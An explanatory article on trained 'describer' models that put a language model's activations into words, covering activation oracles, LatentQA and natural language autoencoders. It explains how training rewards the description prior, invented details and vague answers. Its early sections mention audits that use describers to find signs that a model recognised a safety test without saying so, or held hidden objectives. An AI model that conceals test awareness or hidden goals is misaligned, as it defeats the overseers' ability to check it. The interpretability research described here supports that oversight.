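# When models trained to describe neural activations fail to read them

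## What a trained describer is, and what it means for it to read an activation

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The intermediate lists are called activations. They hold what the model has extracted from its input and prepared for its output, but a person looking at one sees only numbers, often thousands of them. Since 2024, a growing number of researchers have tried to solve this by training a second language model to take in the activations of the first, called the target model, and describe their contents in plain words. The second model is a describer, which papers also call a verbalizer, explainer, decoder or oracle.

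According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic used describers in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, for instance to look for signs that a model had recognised a safety test without mentioning it. But a describer is a full language model, so it can write a fluent, plausible account of almost any text, and some of those accounts will be right even when the describer took nothing from the activation.

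### Activations, layers and token positions

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each one a starting vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a shared channel, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which it adds:

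hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′)

Here hₗ stands for the vectors after layer l. The attention term carries information from one token position to another. The MLP term comes from a small network that works on each position separately and often retrieves facts. The network's input h′ is hₗ₋₁ plus the attention term. From here on, "activation" means the vector at one layer and one token position.

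In models that write from left to right, each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The activation at the last word of a paragraph can therefore contain much information about the whole paragraph, along with whatever the model has computed about the words to come. Every component adds to the same running sum, so traces of the input words, related facts the model has retrieved and preparations for the next word are all added together in a single vector, and nothing marks which is which.

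### Putting the vector into a describer

To insert an activation into a describer, a researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder token that only reserves a position. The describer processes the prompt as usual, except that the researcher replaces or alters the vector at that position.

Replacement is the method of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They bring the activation to a standard length, multiply it by a constant, and insert it where the placeholder's embedding would have gone. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use a question mark as the placeholder and add the activation to the vector that is already there, after the describer's second layer:

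h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

In this formula, h is the describer's own vector at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula uses addition because replacement had made the describer's activations grow excessively during training. Both procedures pass on the activation's direction and discard its original length.

After the injection, the describer writes its answer token by token, like any language model. The probability of each next token depends on the wording of the prompt, the words already written and the injected vector. Only the vector comes from the target model. Whether it has any influence on the answer depends on training, because nothing in the architecture guarantees it.

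### From a line of verse to a description

In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They took the activation at the line break after "grab it", from a layer roughly two thirds of the way through the model, and injected it into a describer whose fixed prompt asks for four or five short text snippets about the vector. The describer had no access to the verse.

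Its output described the text as playful, childish verse, mentioned the carrot, and predicted an ending with a rabbit. It also quoted a sentence that isn't in the prompt, about someone wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer.

The source text mentions the carrot, but the describer invented the jacket. The description alone doesn't show whether the describer read the rabbit from the activation or guessed it. The word does not appear in the first line, but Opus 4.6 went on to write a second line ending in "rabbit", so the describer may have picked up a rhyme that the target model had already prepared. A describer that recovered only "carrot" and "grab it" could also have guessed "rabbit", since few other animals fit both the carrot and the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested for a prepared rhyme by intervening on the target model.

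### The main kinds of describer

The first describers were not trained to describe activations. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) ran a model on one prompt, took the vector of a single token such as "CEO", and patched it into a second run on a different prompt. The second prompt showed several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, so that the model would continue the pattern and output whatever word the patched vector encoded. With another prompt, they interpreted the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, and the output moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression before it reached Alexander. SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) also uses a model to interpret patched vectors without training it for the task. Ghandeharioun and colleagues noted that the computation after the patch can add information that the vector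 did not contain, a limit that also applies to trained describers.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a describer to answer ordinary-language questions about a target model's activations. Each training example consists of activations, a question and a reference answer. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), which extends the method to image generators, gives the example of a target model that talks like a pirate. The activations come from that model, the question asks about its conversational style, and the reference answer is "A pirate-like style". The describer learns to predict that answer token by token. Whoever writes the reference answer has seen the instruction to talk like a pirate, so the answer records what the text contained, and it is an assumption that the activations contain it too.

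Activation oracles are LatentQA describers with much broader training. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts (such as whether the sentiment is positive or a statement is true), and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts up to twenty tokens that came before or after the injected activations. They used about a million examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. The aim was an oracle that accepts any question, including ones unlike those in its training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead took their reference answers from other interpretability methods, so the answers concern the model's internals, such as how strongly a given input token influences the output.

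A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs the describer with a reconstructor, a model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the describer's reward. Before that stage, both models go through a warm start, which is supervised training on activations paired with summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text. The describer doesn't need a question, which appeals to auditors because they don't have to know in advance what to ask. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies an NLA to the difference between two activations, with the aim of describing what distinguishes two models.

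### Four ways to arrive at the same correct sentence

Suppose a user writes to a target model: "My script is in Python. It loads a table with pandas and crashes on the last line. Can you fix it?" (Pandas is a Python library for handling tables.) A researcher gives the describer the activation at the final question mark, and the describer outputs "The user wants help with Python code." This sentence is correct, and the describer could have produced it in at least four ways.

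The target model may have computed what the describer reports. A useful reply has to be in the right programming language, so by the final question mark earlier layers may have written a "Python" component into the activation for later layers to use. The describer then puts that component into words. This is the case interpretability researchers hope for. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses "privileged" only for information that can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Karvonen and colleagues tried to isolate such information with target models trained to give hints about a secret word. The word never appears in the text the target model processes, so a describer cannot obtain it by recovering that text.

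Alternatively, the describer may recover the words "in Python" from traces of the message in the activation and repeat them, which is called text inversion. The description then comes from the activation, but an auditor who has the transcript learns nothing new from it.

The describer may read only "pandas" from the activation and then infer Python from knowledge in its own weights, whether or not the target model made that inference. Anthropic's summary of the oracle work raises the same concern with the example of a model that has registered several features of a user but has not concluded from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationalities might draw that conclusion itself, and its answer would then misrepresent the target model even if the user is Irish.

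The describer may also get no information from the activation. If its training data contained many conversations about code, most of them about Python, then "The user wants help with Python code" is a good default for any activation from a chat. The description prior is the distribution of descriptions that the describer would produce without any information from the activation. A question further limits the likely descriptions. If a describer is asked which programming language the user needs help with, it has only a handful of likely answers, and Python is near the top. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions for this reason. If they had asked an oracle whether the target model represented a user as Russian, the question itself would have suggested an answer.

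Changing the message would separate some of these cases. If the script had been in Julia, a less common language, a describer relying on its prior would still have output "Python". If the message had named a library the describer had no knowledge of, the describer couldn't have inferred the language from the library, but it could still have read a "Python" component that the target model had computed. Actual descriptions can mix all four, taking the general subject from the activation and the details from somewhere else.

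### Reading, truth and faithfulness

A describer reads an activation when its output depends on that activation. Let P(c | v, q) be the probability that the describer makes claim c when given activation v and question q, and let P(c | q) be the average of that probability over activations from many unrelated texts, which stands in for the prior. The describer is reading with respect to c if the two probabilities differ because of the information in v. If they are equal for every activation, it is not reading with respect to c, however often c is correct.

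This is a weak standard, because it excludes only answers that would have been the same without this particular activation. Text inversion meets it. The inference from pandas to Python also meets it, because the describer recovered the word "pandas" from the vector. The same inference would not count if the question had supplied that word. Meeting the standard does not establish that the describer has reported something the target model computed.

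Anyone with the transcript can check whether a description is true of the source text, but that doesn't establish whether the describer read it from the activation. The default answer "Python" is true, but the describer did not read it. A describer that output "Ruby" for every Python conversation and "Python" for every Ruby conversation would be wrong every time, even though its answers depended closely on its input. The white jacket in the carrot verse is plainly false, but no one can tell from the transcript whether something in the activation led to it or whether it came from the describer's stock of likely phrases.

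*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) calls an explanation faithful when the role it attributes to an internal state of the target model is the role that state plays in producing the output. Its benchmark is an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey's team had evidence of an intermediate "Texas" representation. When they swapped it for one related to California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as it should if the representation played the role they had attributed to it.

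A describer can read an activation correctly, produce a true sentence and still fall short of this. Barez and colleagues make the point about probes, small classifiers that researchers train on activations to check whether a piece of information is present. An accurate probe is evidence that the information is there, but it may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. In the Python example, the activation at the question mark might hold a "Python" component that plays no part in the reply, because the model takes the language from an earlier position in the message. "The user wants help with Python code" would still be true, but "The model is using this to choose the language of its reply" would be unfaithful, and a reader could not tell from the transcript.

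For most claims about a model's processing, no experiment like the Dallas one exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they generally lack ground truth for what an activation encodes, and that a describer could infer things the activation doesn't hold. They rely instead on indirect evidence. To study whether a model suspects that it is being tested, they varied how realistic the test looked and checked that the descriptions changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but that the state might encode artificial wording or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested. The objection is sound, and it matters most for hidden objectives and unspoken suspicions, which are what auditors most want describers to find. It is easier to establish that a describer reads the activation, because a researcher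 can swap one activation for another and see whether the description changes, without knowing what either activation means.

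## How matching reference descriptions rewards the prior

LatentQA describers and activation oracles learn from reference descriptions, as does a natural language autoencoder during its warm start. Training raises the probability that the describer assigns to the reference text. The describer can raise that probability substantially without using the activation, by learning which descriptions are common and how their writers tend to phrase them.

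### What the training loss measures

The loss behind this training is cross-entropy. If the describer gives the reference description d the probability q(d | v) when it receives activation v, the loss is −log₂ q(d | v), measured in bits. One bit is the cost of guessing between two equally likely options. Let p(d | v) be the true distribution of references for activation v. Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p plus log₂(p/q), the average loss splits into two parts:

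average loss = H(D | V) + average over v of KL( p(· | v) ‖ q(· | v) )

The conditional entropy H(D | V) is the uncertainty about the description that remains once the activation is known, which no describer can remove. The KL divergence measures how far the describer's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the lowest possible average loss is H(D | V).

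A describer that ignores the activation has to use the same distribution for every input. Its best choice is the overall distribution of references, p(d), which costs H(D) bits on average. The most that reading can save is therefore

I(D; V) = H(D) − H(D | V)

which is the mutual information between descriptions and activations. When the describer also receives a question, every term is conditional on that question, and the activation earns credit only for what the question hasn't already given away.

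The reduction in loss from reading an activation is easier to notice when the describer has little else to predict. Karvonen and colleagues ask their oracles yes-or-no questions. Each answer carries at most one bit, but it is a single word, so a describer that ignores its input has a clearly higher loss. In a description of several sentences, the same bit accounts for only a small part of the total loss.

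### A worked example

Suppose each reference description is 40 tokens long and covers one of 8 equally likely topics and one of 64 equally likely details within that topic. Specifying the topic takes 3 bits, and specifying the detail takes 6. Suppose also that the same content can be phrased in so many ways that specifying the wording takes another 80 bits, and that the activation determines the topic and detail but carries no information about the wording.

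| What the describer reads | Bits per description | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89 | 2.23 |
| The topic | 86 | 2.15 |
| The topic and the detail | 80 | 2.00 |

Reading the topic lowers the loss by about 3%, and reading everything lowers it by about 10%. Small differences in how well describers model the wording can hide these gains. A describer that reads everything but whose poor model of the wording adds 7 bits has a loss of 87 bits, which is higher than that of a describer that reads only the topic but models the wording perfectly. The gains are even harder to see on a training curve. If the untrained describer starts at 200 bits, learning the prior lowers the loss by 111 bits, and reading everything lowers it by another 9.

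Something similar happens in practice. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) kept a language model frozen and trained only a small adapter that transforms each vector before injection. The simplest useful version multiplies the vector by a constant and adds a bias, a second vector that is the same for every input. On their main comparison, the loss was 4.83 without an adapter, 4.54 with the multiplication alone, 1.79 with both, and 1.62 with their best adapter. The bias carries no information about the individual input, yet adding it produced about 85% of the total improvement. Pepper and colleagues call it an "interpretation prior".

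That percentage does not show that the model ignored its input. The adapter still passed on the activation in every run, and the bias may have helped the model use the activation, in addition to showing it what a label looks like. When Pepper and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter on vectors for Wikipedia topics, the descriptions matched the correct topic in 79% of held-out cases, against 1% for the untrained method. The model was clearly reading the vectors, but nobody could have inferred this from the share of the loss that the bias removed.

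Reading the activation lowers the training loss only a little, and only on a few tokens. During training, the describer predicts each token of the reference with the preceding reference tokens as context. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use the example of a sentence about the 2002 Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted. After "Directors Guild of", any language model can predict "America" without the activation. The activation helps with the name of the award, the date and the host, but Zhao and colleagues point out that cross-entropy gives those tokens no more weight than the others. Outside training, the describer continues from its own earlier words instead of the reference's. If it starts with the wrong award, it will tend to add a host and a date that fit that award.

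In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) warn against trusting the loss. When they trained oracles to predict the tokens before or after an activation, the loss fell very predictably with more training. But they saw a risk that the oracle was only fitting surface statistics, without improving on their evaluations. Most of the gain on those evaluations came within the first tenth of training.

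### Invented details and vague answers from the same model

The earlier describer reads the topic but not the detail. If 90% of the references name one of the 64 details and 10% use a generic phrase, such as "an award ceremony", the describer minimises its loss by giving each detail a probability of about 1.4% and the generic phrase a probability of 10%.

What the model writes then depends on how its text is generated. Sampling produces a specific detail nine times in ten, and that detail is wrong in 63 cases out of 64. Always taking the most likely option produces the generic phrase every time, because the 90% probability of a specific detail is split 64 ways. The model's probabilities are exactly right for what it has read, but someone reading a single description doesn't see them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles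 often answer even when their confidence is low.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports both faults in publicly released oracles. Their answers were often too vague to disprove, and when the testers pushed for specifics, the oracles produced confident but made-up details.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found direct evidence that generic words crowd out the right answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, they tested four oracles on models that hide a secret word. In free text, words like "secret" took probability away from the word the oracle was supposed to find. When each oracle instead scored 20 candidate words, accuracy rose for all four and more than doubled for one. The oracles had read more than their free-text answers showed, although an auditor often won't have a list of candidates to give them.

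Asking the oracle how sure it is does not solve the problem. Torrielli and colleagues had the oracles rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found no useful signal in any oracle's ratings. In one pair of samples, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct answer and an incorrect one. When the researchers sampled each answer twenty times, the correct one came back 75% of the time and the incorrect one 10%.

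### References that name what the activation lacks

The example so far assumes that the activation contains everything in the reference except its wording. That may not hold when the reference is written from the source text. For instance, a name at the start of a paragraph may not be recoverable from the activation at the paragraph's end.

If the activation encodes the topic but not the detail, the lowest achievable loss in the example is 86 bits. A describer reaches it only by spreading its probability evenly over the 64 details and naming one of them as often as the references do. A describer whose output stated that the detail couldn't be determined would have a higher loss, because the references never contain such a statement. Successful training here therefore produces a describer that invents details, and neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model would fix this.

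Bauer and colleagues suspect that the LatentQA dataset has this fault. Its questions are about details of a complicated prompt, and they think the answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations. They think training on these questions therefore encourages little beyond text inversion, and may directly encourage guessing when the information is missing. Replacing the dataset raised their oracle's overall score more than any other single change, but the new dataset differed in several ways, so the improvement does not show how much damage the unanswerable questions had done.

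Zhao and colleagues show the guessing more clearly. They took 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, each giving a patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one key finding. They injected the activation of each summary's last token into three describers trained on question-and-answer pairs. The describers identified the patient's sex in at least 99% of cases and scored about 0.5 out of 1 on the complaint. They invented a name for 87% to 99% of the patients and gave the correct one for at most 9%.

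Cross-entropy alone cannot be the reason. In the same test, Zhao and colleagues used a model they had also trained with cross-entropy, but to reproduce the source text from the activation. A separate model then answered the questions from the reproduced text. Together, the two models invented a name in only 6% of cases, although they never found the correct one. This is probably because the reproduced text can lack a name, which leaves the second model nothing to report, whereas a describer trained on questions has seen an answer follow almost every question.

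Random errors in the references do less harm than systematic ones. If annotators mislabel activations at random, the correct label may still be the most common one for activations of a given kind, and the describer can learn it. Pepper and colleagues trained their adapter on labels for directions in a target model's activations, then tested whether each label, used as a prompt, led a model to write text that activated the right direction. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the adapter's labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the labels it was trained on. Training can average out random mistakes in this way, but not a habit of always naming a patient.

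### Rewards from a judge

Reinforcement learning removes one weakness of cross-entropy. The describer writes a complete description, a judge model scores it against the reference, and training makes high-scoring descriptions more likely. Two descriptions with the same content should earn the same score however they phrase it, so the 80 bits of wording no longer count toward the objective.

What remains depends on how the judge treats vague answers. Suppose that a generic answer always earns 0.5, while a specific answer earns 1 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. A describer that believes its specific answer with probability p can expect

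p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p

This exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 37.5%. If the describer knows the topic but 64 details are equally likely, guessing a detail earns about 0.21 on average, so it scores higher by naming only the topic. Training may therefore settle on vague answers before the describer has learned to find the detail. If it has narrowed the details to two, guessing earns 0.6 on average, so it will name one and be wrong half the time.

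The threshold applies to confidence from any source, including the prior. If 60% of the programming conversations in the training data concern Python, a describer that always answers "Python" earns 0.68 without reading anything. Reading the language correctly every time would earn 1, so the describer still has a good reason to learn to read it. This reward gives reading much more weight than cross-entropy did, where the detail accounted for 6 of 89 bits.

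If the judge mistakenly accepts wrong specific answers 37.5% of the time, those answers score 0.5 on average, the same as generic ones. Above that error rate, a made-up specific answer scores higher on average than a true but generic one.

Bauer and colleagues tried two ways to improve a finished oracle. They first used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. The results were unstable, and the oracle frequently collapsed into a narrow range of outputs. They then tried reinforcement learning with a rubric that rewarded answers for being specific, following instructions and changing when the activations came from a different context. Scores rose on some evaluations and fell on others. Even with explicit criteria, they found it hard to get a judge model to tell good oracle answers from bad ones, which they consider the main obstacle.

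Zhao and colleagues had more success with preference training, but their results show how a judge can overlook exact details. They sampled eight reconstructions of the source text for each activation. A second model tried to answer a question about the gist from each reconstruction, a judge scored its answer, and training favoured the reconstructions that scored best. On a scale from 0 to 1, recovery of the gist rose from 0.25 to 0.36, and answers to questions about details improved from 0.34 to 0.42. But the overlap between the names and numbers in the reconstruction and those in the source fell from 0.23 to 0.20. Rewarding answers to the detail questions also lowered the overlap, to 0.22. Vagueness can't fully explain the drop, since the answers about details improved. But Zhao and colleagues asked only one detail question per text, so a reconstruction could get the other names and numbers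 wrong without lowering its score.

### Earlier attempts to discount common descriptions

Researchers describing neurons in vision models encountered the preference for generic text before anyone trained an activation oracle. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called MILAN, which represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the relevant regions marked, and looks for a description of what those regions have in common. Human annotators given this task often wrote descriptions that were true but too general, such as "text" for a neuron that responded specifically to text on screens.

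MILAN therefore scores a description d for a set of images E by its pointwise mutual information:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The second term subtracts the log probability that people would use this description for any neuron. The average score over matched pairs of descriptions and inputs is the mutual information from the cross-entropy calculation. In the worked example, a reference with the correct topic and detail has a log probability of −80 bits given the activation and −89 bits without it. The difference of 9 bits equals the information available to read from the activation, because the wording contributes equally to both terms and cancels out. A phrase that suits every input equally well scores zero, however probable it is.

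Subtracting all of log p(d) produced awkward English, because it also penalises ordinary words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore subtracted only a fifth of it, and used the result to re-rank 50 candidates that were already likely under the captioning model. On four vision networks, this raised the similarity to human descriptions by 0.01 to 0.08, from starting values of 0.27 to 0.34. The comparison may undervalue the method, since the human descriptions were sometimes generic too. MILAN still produced phrases like "similar color patterns" for unfamiliar concepts, and it mislabelled some brass instruments as noodle dishes. Discounting common phrases favours specific descriptions, but it can't supply information that the describer failed to extract.

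The same fault appears in two other areas of machine learning. Variational autoencoders for text compress a sentence into a vector and train a decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. A strong decoder can predict each word so well from the words before it that it stops using the vector, a failure called posterior collapse. The training objective also penalizes putting information into the vector, so ignoring it can be the optimal solution. Describers are trained without such a penalty, and reading the activation always lowers their loss, if only slightly. In visual question answering, models learned to answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, without looking at the picture. Researchers responded with datasets that pair the same question with images that call for different answers, so a model that ignores the image gets at least one wrong.

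### Models trained to explain their own features

Li and colleagues' 2025 work on models that explain their own computations provides some of the best evidence on how much describers still learn to read activations when trained on references, because it compares several describers trained on identical references. Any of them could learn the same prior, so large differences between them must come from something other than the prior.

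Their main target was Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, called features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A public database supplied a short label for each feature, which a language model had generated from texts that activate the feature. Li and colleagues trained each describer with cross-entropy to produce the label from the feature's vector and layer number. They then tested it on 1,550 held-out features and on full activations, which were not in its training data.

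For comparison, they used two methods without a trained describer. One returned the label of the most similar training feature. The other was SelfIE, the untrained patching method, for which they tried five injection strengths and kept the best result. A judge scored how well each description matched the reference label. Full activations have no reference label, so a simulator used the description to predict where in a text the vector would be active, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the vector's actual activity. Both scores are multiplied by 100 here.

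| Describer | Held-out features (judge) | Full activations (simulator) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 43.3 |

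The two rows for Llama-3.1-70B give the best evidence about reading. A describer that differs in size from its target needs a projection to convert the target's vectors to its own dimensions. In one version this projection started out random, and in the other Li and colleagues had first trained it to map the target's activations onto the larger model's. The describer and the labels were the same in both, so better knowledge of common labels can't explain why the score on full activations rose from 12.6 in the first version to 33.8 in the second.

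For held-out features, the scores are closer together and harder to interpret. The judge gives partial credit for related labels, so a describer could score some points by defaulting to a common label, and Li and colleagues don't report how a describer scores on this task without a vector. Their experiments with less data give a rough idea of how much the prior contributes. After training on 0.8% of the features, or about 32,000 labels, Qwen3-8B had reached 35% of its final score on one of the two measures for held-out features and 24% on the other. That many labels were surely enough to learn which ones are common, so most of its final score must have come from learning to interpret the vectors.

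Matching the reference also hid some successes. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of these cases to faulty or ambiguous reference labels and only 27% to plain errors by the describer. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", but its reference label was about technical and computational terms. The describer correctly identified the feature as a marker of comparisons and contrasts, but received no credit.

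A second task shows how much a describer can achieve without the vector. Li and colleagues replaced part of the target's computation on one sentence with the corresponding part from another, and trained describers to predict whether and how the output would change. The describer received the original sentence, the affected layers and token, and the inserted vector. When Qwen3-8B described itself, 64.0% of its predictions exactly matched the actual outcome, compared with 59.9% when it was trained without the vector.

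The counts Li and colleagues published for the version with Llama-3.1-8B as the target suggest why removing the vector lowered the score so little. They had balanced the data so that about half the interventions changed the output, but this was not true at each position. For words that express the relation in the sentence, such as "is the capital of", interventions in the last quarter of the layers left the output unchanged in 348 test cases and changed it in 22. A rule that looks only at the layers and the kind of token, and picks whichever outcome was more common in training, would be right in about 75% of the test cases. Its F1 score, which balances the two kinds of error, would be about 74. The describer scored 73.9 without the vector and 77.5 with it, so it needed little information from the activation to score as well as it did, though it may not have used this rule.

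This matters for the work's main conclusion, that models explain themselves better than other models can, which Li and colleagues call privileged access. When Llama-3.1-8B was given the vector and described the interventions on Qwen3-8B, 54.1% of its descriptions matched the reference exactly. Qwen3-8B did better on itself even without the vector, so more than half of its advantage does not come from reading the injected activation. Since the sentence was in the prompt, Qwen3-8B could work out its own likely answer by processing it again. In a further task, the describers predicted how removing a hint from a question would change the target's answer. Qwen3-8B scored 83.4% on itself, against 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, but this task involved no injected activation.

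For feature descriptions, compatibility between the two models' vectors explains the results better than self-knowledge does. Llama-3-8B, a separate model from the target, did just as well, and its activations are very similar to the target's. Qwen3-8B's raw activations have almost no similarity to the target's. Li and colleagues report that descriptions generally improve with this similarity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a conceptual objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that also applies here. Every computation in a language model uses its hidden states, so success at a task defined by those states doesn't show that the model represents them as its own.

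Later work on predicting behaviour has not settled whether self-explanation has an advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Introspective Coupling*, by Guo, Ruis and colleagues, found that models trained to explain the predictions of similar models often gave explanations that fitted their own current behaviour better than that of the models they were meant to explain. This happened only while the explanations in the training data stayed close enough to the model's own behaviour. If an auditor trains a describer from a copy of one model and applies it to another, the describer may give a fluent account that is accurate about the wrong model.

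## How rebuilding the activation is used as a reward

A natural language autoencoder needs reference descriptions only for its warm start. After that, the reward comes from the reconstructor. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can check a description of an activation directly, but researchers can measure how closely a rebuilt activation matches the original.

### One training step

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin each step with a batch of activations that the target model produced while processing ordinary text. They scale every activation to length 1. For each activation v, the describer samples a group of different descriptions. The reconstructor receives one description d at a time, without the activation, and outputs a vector R(d). The error of that description is the squared distance between the two vectors:

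e(v, d) = ‖v − R(d)‖²

The training loss is the average of this error over the activations and the descriptions that the describer writes for them.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside a short fixed prompt. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant vector) turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token of the prompt into R(d). Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is necessary because a model that has just processed a description is in a different state from a model partway through the original text.

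The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. That method doesn't work for the describer, because its output is made of whole words, which can't be changed slightly to see whether the error falls. The describer therefore learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the negative of the error, r = −e(v, d).

For their open-model versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each description only with others of the same activation. The advantage of description i is

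Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a description more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Take the activation from the message about the crashing Python script, and suppose the describer samples four descriptions with these made-up errors:

| Description | Error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a Python script that uses pandas | 0.20 | +0.98 |
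| Help with Python code | 0.26 | +0.59 |
| Help with a technical problem | 0.34 | +0.07 |
| A recipe for lentil soup | 0.60 | −1.64 |

The describer becomes more likely to mention pandas and much less likely to mention soup, although nobody supplied a correct description.

Both models update on the same batch. The describer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer, and the reconstructor's gradient does not reach the describer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports runs on Qwen3-8B that took 500 steps, each with 256 activations and eight descriptions per activation, so the describer wrote about a million descriptions in all.

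Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also take the logarithm of the error before using it as a reward. They added this step because a few unusually long activations in Gemma-3-27B had produced extreme errors, but scaling activations to length 1 has since removed that problem. In informal tests, training without the logarithm was slower but produced substantially better-written descriptions at the same reconstruction quality.

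### The score and the warm start

An error of 0.3 may be good for one target model and poor for another, depending on how widely the model's activations spread. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) takes the spread into account:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖v − R(d)‖²) / (average of ‖v − v̄‖²)

Here v̄ is the mean activation, and the denominator is the error of a system that always outputs v̄. FVE is 0 for such a system and 1 for a perfect rebuild. Across target models, a lower FVE does not necessarily mean less informative descriptions. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of how much its descriptions revealed.

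The describer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The describer has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word's embedding, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it produced nonsense without preparation. The warm start prevents this. The describer learns to produce Opus 4.5's summary of a randomly cut text from the text's last activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary.

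The prompt asks Opus for the four or five features of a text that are most important to a language model for predicting the next words, rather than for an ordinary summary. The last feature must cover the very end of the text. When an article on a Korean political purge of 1519 broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Opus noted that the rest of "Joseon" had to follow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mostly raw text instead of chats so that Opus would not speculate about an assistant's thoughts.

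The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. The finished Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

Results on smaller models are similar. The model card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, a describer released with the method, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the training data. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.75 after rerunning the recipe on three open models. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models by editing descriptions of their activations, reports a rise from 0.50 to 0.63 on the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

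### The KL penalty and the length limit

During reinforcement learning, the describer's objective also contains a penalty for moving away from its warm-started self:

average reward − β · KL( q(· | v) ‖ q₀(· | v) )

The describer in training assigns probabilities q, and the warm-started describer assigns probabilities q₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly the reward penalizes departures from q₀; Bazzani and Mossing used 0.01. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trainers in practice estimate the divergence by sampling tokens from the current model and comparing the probabilities both models assign them.

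The penalty discourages text that the reconstructor can use but a person cannot understand. It also helps preserve the writing habits the describer learned during the warm start. Opus wrote its summaries as short paragraphs with bold headings, and the describer still wrote this way at the end of training.

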